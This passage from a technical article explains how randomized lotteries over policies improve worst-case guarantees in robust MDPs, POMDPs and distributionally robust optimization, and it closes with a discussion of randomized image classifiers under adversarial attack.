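Nature's weights can be used to check that a guarantee is the best possible. When model 1 has weight 0.375, neither A nor B averages more than 0.65, so no lottery over them can guarantee more than 0.65.

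The same weights can be used to check whether adding a new policy would improve the guarantee. Suppose a policy F succeeds with probability 0.2 in model 1 and 0.95 in model 2. Its weighted average is 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.95, or about 0.669, which is above 0.65, so adding it helps. The new best lottery draws A with probability 0.652 and F with probability 0.348, drops B, and guarantees 0.657. F has by far the worst component bound of the three, and the new lottery's averaged bound is only 0.40, but F improves the guarantee because it does very well in model 2, where A does badly.

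Operations researchers turn this test into an algorithm called column generation. It starts with a few policies, solves the linear program, searches for a policy that does better than v against nature's current weights, adds it, and repeats until no such policy exists. The final lottery is the best over all policies, including the many never added to the program.

### Why N models need at most N policies

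Even with a million policies to choose from, some optimal mixture uses no more policies than there are models. The linear program has n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and v, and some corner of the permitted region is optimal. At a corner, at least n + 1 constraints hold with equality. One of them is the requirement that the weights add up to one, and at most N are constraints for models. The rest, at least n − N of them, have the form λ_i = 0, so at most N policies have positive weight.

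*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* proves the same bound for lotteries over all deterministic policies when the agent only partly observes the state. So with two models, some lottery over two deterministic policies is as good as any policy.

These two policies may not be the best ones for any single model, so an engineer who mixes the best policies for each model can miss a better mixture. The paper gives an example with two environments, each with a different best action. A coin toss between these two actions guarantees 0.5, while a coin toss between two other actions, neither of which is best in either environment, guarantees 0.75.

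### Bracketing the answer for continuous sets

When the model set is a family of intervals, no table can list every model, but two quick calculations still give limits on the mixture's worst case. The averaged bound is a lower limit. For an upper limit, we take the worst model of each component, compute the mixture's value in each of these models, and keep the smallest. This works because the mixture's worst case can't be higher than its value in any model in the set. We use the components' worst models because they are likely to give low values, and verifiers can often supply them. For n policies, this takes n² evaluations.

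If the two limits are equal, the gain is zero and no further computation is needed. For A and B, the limits are 0.45 and 0.65, and the upper limit happens to be exact.

The upper limit can also be far too high, because the mixture's worst model may not be the worst for any component. Suppose policy A needs two steps to go well, each with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1, and policy B needs two steps that each go well with probability 1 − p. A succeeds with probability p² and B with probability (1 − p)². Both have a worst case of 0, A at p = 0 and B at p = 1, so the lower limit is 0. An even lottery between them succeeds with probability 0.5 at both of these values of p, so the upper limit is 0.5. The lottery's true worst case is 0.25, at p = 0.5.

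Trying p = 0.5 lowers the upper limit to 0.25. To raise the lower limit, we can cut the model set into pieces, compute the averaged bound on each piece, and take the smallest result. This is valid because the true model lies in one of the pieces and the averaged bound holds there.

| Equal pieces of the interval for p | Lower limit for the even lottery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.156 |
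| 10 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 0.245 |

Within a small piece, the components' worst models are close together, so allowing a different model for each component makes little difference. A verifier also loses little by using the piece's rectangular hull, which adds only models similar to those already in the piece.

The drawback is the number of pieces, since dividing the ranges of ten unknown probabilities into ten pieces each gives ten billion combinations. Practical programs use branch and bound, which divides a piece further only if its lower limit is still below the best upper limit found so far. Even so, the method works better for sets that depend on a few unknown numbers than for sets that depend on hundreds.

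### What makes the general problem hard

Verifying a single policy can be hard if the set isn't rectangular, and verifying a lottery is at least as hard, since the lottery may put all its weight on one policy. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on the classic problem of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

The towns become states. The agent has only one action, so there is nothing for it to decide. It starts in its home town and earns 1 each time it is there. Nature chooses the probabilities of the roads out of each town, subject to one further condition, that the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to one. Nature wants to keep the agent away from home, but this condition prevents the average time between visits from exceeding the number of towns, n. With discounting, the lowest return nature can hope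 for comes from visits exactly n steps apart, which gives

1/(1 − γⁿ).

With ten towns and γ = 0.9, that is about 1.54. Nature can achieve it if and only if the round trip exists. A fast method for computing worst cases over such sets would therefore solve this NP-complete puzzle. The set is non-rectangular because the condition on incoming roads links the probabilities out of different towns.

Finding the best deterministic policy is hard in another way, even with two models. Suppose a run has one step for each number in a list, say 3, 5, 6 and 8. At each step, action 1 earns the number if model 1 is true, action 2 earns it if model 2 is true, and the agent sees no rewards until the end. A deterministic policy splits the list into two groups, and its guarantee is the smaller total. It can guarantee half of the overall total only if the list splits into two groups with equal totals, as here,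 where 3 + 8 = 5 + 6 = 11. Deciding whether a list splits this way is another NP-complete problem. An even lottery between "always action 1" and "always action 2" guarantees half the total without any search.

Even with randomization, the search can still be hard when the models differ in their transitions. What the agent sees is then evidence about which model is true, so a good plan may depend on the entire history. With two actions and two possible observations after each, a five-action plan has to specify an action for each of 31 possible histories, so there are 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic plans. Column generation avoids listing them, but each of its searches is then a planning problem in which the agent doesn't know which model is true.

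The problem is easier for rectangular sets, and Pérez gives fairly precise bounds on its complexity when the sets are defined by linear inequalities. For state-action rectangular sets, deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP, because a program can guess a memoryless deterministic policy and check it quickly. For state rectangular sets, where the best policy may randomize, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A fast general algorithm for either case would also solve parity games, a verification problem for which researchers have long sought a polynomial-time method.

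Pérez shows that, for a fixed discount factor, a version of policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, takes polynomial time on state-action rectangular sets. The method solves linear programs, so in this analysis the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many digits the probabilities have. Pérez notes that other researchers had recently avoided this dependence for sets that limit only the largest change in any one probability.

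### Several environments and a hidden state

Bovy and colleagues use the linear program above to find the best lottery when the agent sees neither the true model nor the full state. They add the model's identity to the state as a fixed part that the agent can't see. This turns a list of models into a single model with an unknown starting state, and nature chooses only the probability of each starting state.

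Standard methods for hidden states already represent a deterministic policy as a list of its values, one for each starting point. This list is a row of the table. For a short run, the program can build the rows for one-step policies, use them to build those for two-step policies, and so on, discarding any row that another row matches or beats at every starting point. It then solves the linear program for the agent's weights.

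For long runs there are too many rows, so they use an approximate method called AB-HSVI. It keeps a set of policies, which gives a lower limit on the best achievable value from each distribution over starting points, and a separate upper limit on that value. The linear program finds nature's best weights against the current policies. AB-HSVI then uses those weights as the starting distribution and searches for better policies from it, which tightens both limits, and solves the linear program again. It stops when the two limits nearly agree at nature's weights. If time runs out earlier, the lottery found so far still has a valid guarantee, though a better lottery may exist.

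The method was tested on randomly generated versions of the endangered-bird problem, with a time limit of one hour. With three states, three actions and three experts who disagreed only about transitions, it finished in 58 seconds. When the experts also disagreed about what an observer would see, it took 34 minutes. With a fourth state, it ran out of time with a guarantee of about 56 and an upper bound 29 higher.

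Their other test is a standard problem called RockSample, in which a rover crosses a grid to collect samples from rocks. The environments differ in which rocks are worth sampling. On a seven-by-seven grid with two environments and the rocks nearby, the method took 21 minutes, and with three environments it didn't finish within the hour. On a three-by-three grid with two environments, finding the lottery took about twice as long as solving the environments separately. It took 18 times as long with three environments and 65 times as long with four.

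With the extra time, the lottery guaranteed nearly as much reward as the agent could get if it knew the environment, and far more than it would get by using the best policy for the wrong environment.

In 2026, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* showed that, for runs of a fixed length, deciding whether any policy guarantees a given value is PSPACE-complete. This was already true with a single environment, so adding environments doesn't move the problem into a harder class. Because N environments need at most N deterministic policies, a program can construct these policies one action at a time, erasing each part of a plan once it has computed that part's value.

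The paper also gives an exact algorithm that needs more memory but less time. On one robot-navigation problem with two environments, it took 0.02 seconds, while the program of Bovy and colleagues, set to zero error, took 304 seconds. It solved a RockSample problem with 35 environments and 574 reachable states in 13 minutes. But the longest problem it solved within an hour had only seven steps, and the number of steps affected computing time more than the number of states or environments did.

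### How much randomizing saves in planning problems

The largest set of measurements comes from operations research. In *The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Delage and Saif (2018) compared the best single plan with the best lottery over plans by worst-case expected cost. That paper and its journal version, Delage and Saif (2022), cover the same three kinds of problem.

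They compare a lottery with the best single plan, whereas the mixing gain compares it with the average of its own components. The best single plan is at least as good as every component, so the improvement they report can't exceed the lottery's mixing gain. The lottery over A and B improves on the better policy by 0.15, and its mixing gain is 0.20.

In the assignment problem, a planner matches 15 customers with 15 suppliers, and each of the 225 possible pairs has an uncertain cost. Nature chooses the probability distribution of the costs from a Wasserstein ball around ten observations. The ball's radius limits how far this distribution can be from the data. Delage and Saif generated 20 random instances and tried a range of radii.

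At the radius where lotteries helped most, they reduced the worst-case cost by 27.1% on average and by 31.1% in the best instance. At every radius above zero, the best lotteries found mixed between 17 and 167 plans. The limit of N policies for N models doesn't apply here because the set contains infinitely many distributions, but a similar argument based on the number of decision variables gives a limit of 226 plans.

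Finding a lottery was also faster, taking 1.2 seconds on average compared with 527 seconds for the best single plan, and some single plans took more than nine hours. As with splitting the list of numbers, lotteries are easier to find because averages of plans form a continuous region, which a linear program can search, while single plans are isolated points.

Delage and Saif attribute the saving to the number of costs that affect the planner. A single plan depends on only 15 of the 225 costs, so nature can concentrate its limited changes on those. A lottery spreads the planner's exposure over many more costs, so raising any one of them does little damage.

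The saving disappeared at both ends of the range of radii. At radius zero, the set contains only one distribution, so a lottery gains nothing. At a very large radius, the set includes a distribution that raises every cost to its maximum at once. That distribution is the worst case for every plan, so a lottery again gains nothing.

A small example with two plans shows the same pattern. Each plan costs 10, and each cost can rise by at most 8, with a limit on the total increase.

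| Limit on the total increase | Worst-case cost of one plan | Worst-case cost of an even lottery | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 14% |
| 8 | 18 | 14 | 22% |
| 12 | 18 | 16 | 11% |
| 16 | 18 | 18 | 0% |

The saving comes from the limit on the total. Without that limit, the set would be like a state-action rectangular one, where a lottery over plans that share no uncertain cost gains nothing.

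Savings were much smaller when the planner had to decide where to open warehouses. With 100 possible sites and no limit on how much each warehouse could supply, the saving was below 2.5% in all 20 instances and averaged 1.5% at the best radius. When the warehouses had limited capacity, the largest saving was 4.3% and the averages were mostly below 2%.

A quick calculation can show in advance that a lottery would save too little to be worthwhile. Suppose the planner could carry out fractions of plans, such as half a warehouse at each of two sites. If costs are convex, meaning that a blend of two plans costs no more than the average of their costs, the best fractional plan costs no more than the best lottery. A lottery therefore saves at most the difference in cost between the best whole plan and the best fractional one. For the warehouses without capacity limits, this bound was below 3% in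 every instance and took about a second to compute. With capacity limits, it was far too high to be informative. In the assignment problem, the bound is exact because costs are linear.

Delage and Saif expect large savings in other problems where a plan uses only a few of many uncertain quantities, such as finding a route through a road network. Planning a route when any road may have delays, but not all at once, resembles the assignment problem more than the warehouse problem.

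### Intercepting smugglers, and a test on new data

In *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*, Sadana and Delage (2020) studied an agency that closes links in a network to limit a flow of illegal goods. The smugglers see which links are closed and send as much as they can through the rest. The agency doesn't know the links' capacities. It has 20 observed scenarios, and nature may change their probabilities within a limit.

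The agency minimizes the expected shortfall of the flow over the worst 95% of outcomes, which include the results of its own random choice. Under this kind of criterion, a lottery can score worse than each of its components. But an average over the worst 95% of outcomes is close to an ordinary average, so hedging can still help.

On a small network where the agency could close one link, they repeated the experiment with 100 sets of scenarios for each limit on nature. When nature couldn't change the probabilities, a single plan was always best. At the widest limit, the lottery gave no improvement in 78 of the 100 sets, less than 1% in 14, and an average of 4.7% in the other eight.

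They also tested the plans on 100,000 new scenarios from the distribution that had generated the data, but only in the 26 cases, across all the limits, where the lottery had improved the worst case by at least 1%. The lottery did better than the single plan in all 26, and for the three widest limits it reduced the shortfall by an average of 17% to 19%. These reductions are larger than the worst-case figures would suggest, but they come from selected cases on one small network.

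A lottery can't do better than every plan in it when the distribution is known, so in each case some plan in the lottery would have done at least as well on the new scenarios. The agency couldn't know which, because with only 20 scenarios the plan that looked best was often the wrong one. The lottery reduced the loss from choosing wrongly.

### Randomized image classifiers

In the work on assignments and warehouses, the programs computed the worst case to within a small tolerance. Research on image recognition shows what can happen when a program only searches for the worst case.

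Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can often fool an image classifier. In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed drawing one of two classifiers at random for each image. The attacker knows both classifiers and the odds but not the result of the draw, so the permitted changes to an image correspond to the model set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they reported that the mixture was more accurate under attack than a single classifier with the usual defensive training.

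To measure accuracy under attack, researchers search for a harmful change, typically by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The accuracy under the change they find is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, which may be much lower if the search is poor.

Searches of this kind can miss a lottery's worst case when opposite changes fool its classifiers. Suppose that brightening part of an image would fool one classifier and darkening it would fool the other. If an attack follows the average of the two directions, they may cancel and leave the image unchanged. The lottery then appears to be always correct, even though either change would have reduced its chance of a correct answer to one half.

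*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the standard adapted attack can miss harmful changes for similar reasons. The paper's stronger attack takes the classifiers one at a time and tries to fool each without losing its success against the others. Under this attack, the randomized classifiers were more vulnerable than single classifiers with the usual defensive training, so the apparent gain had come from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

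That result didn't show that randomizing is useless. For a single image, an even lottery between two classifiers has four possible outcomes:

| What the permitted changes can do | Average of the separate worst cases | Even lottery's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fool neither classifier | 1 | 1 |
| Fool only one of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fool each, but never both with the same change | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fool both with the same change | 0 | 0 |

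Only the third kind of image produces a gain. If 30% of images are of this kind, the lottery's accuracy under attack is 15 percentage points above the average for the two classifiers. It is hard to prove that an image is of the third kind and not the fourth. If an attack finds no change that fools both classifiers at once, one may still exist, so a proof has to cover every permitted change, as a verifier's lower bound does.

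In a later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out when a randomized set of classifiers can be better than its members, and used those conditions to design a training method whose ensembles held up under strong attacks. In the same year, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that when there are only two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. That deterministic classifier may lie outside the family the designer can train, in which case the randomized one can still be the best option available.
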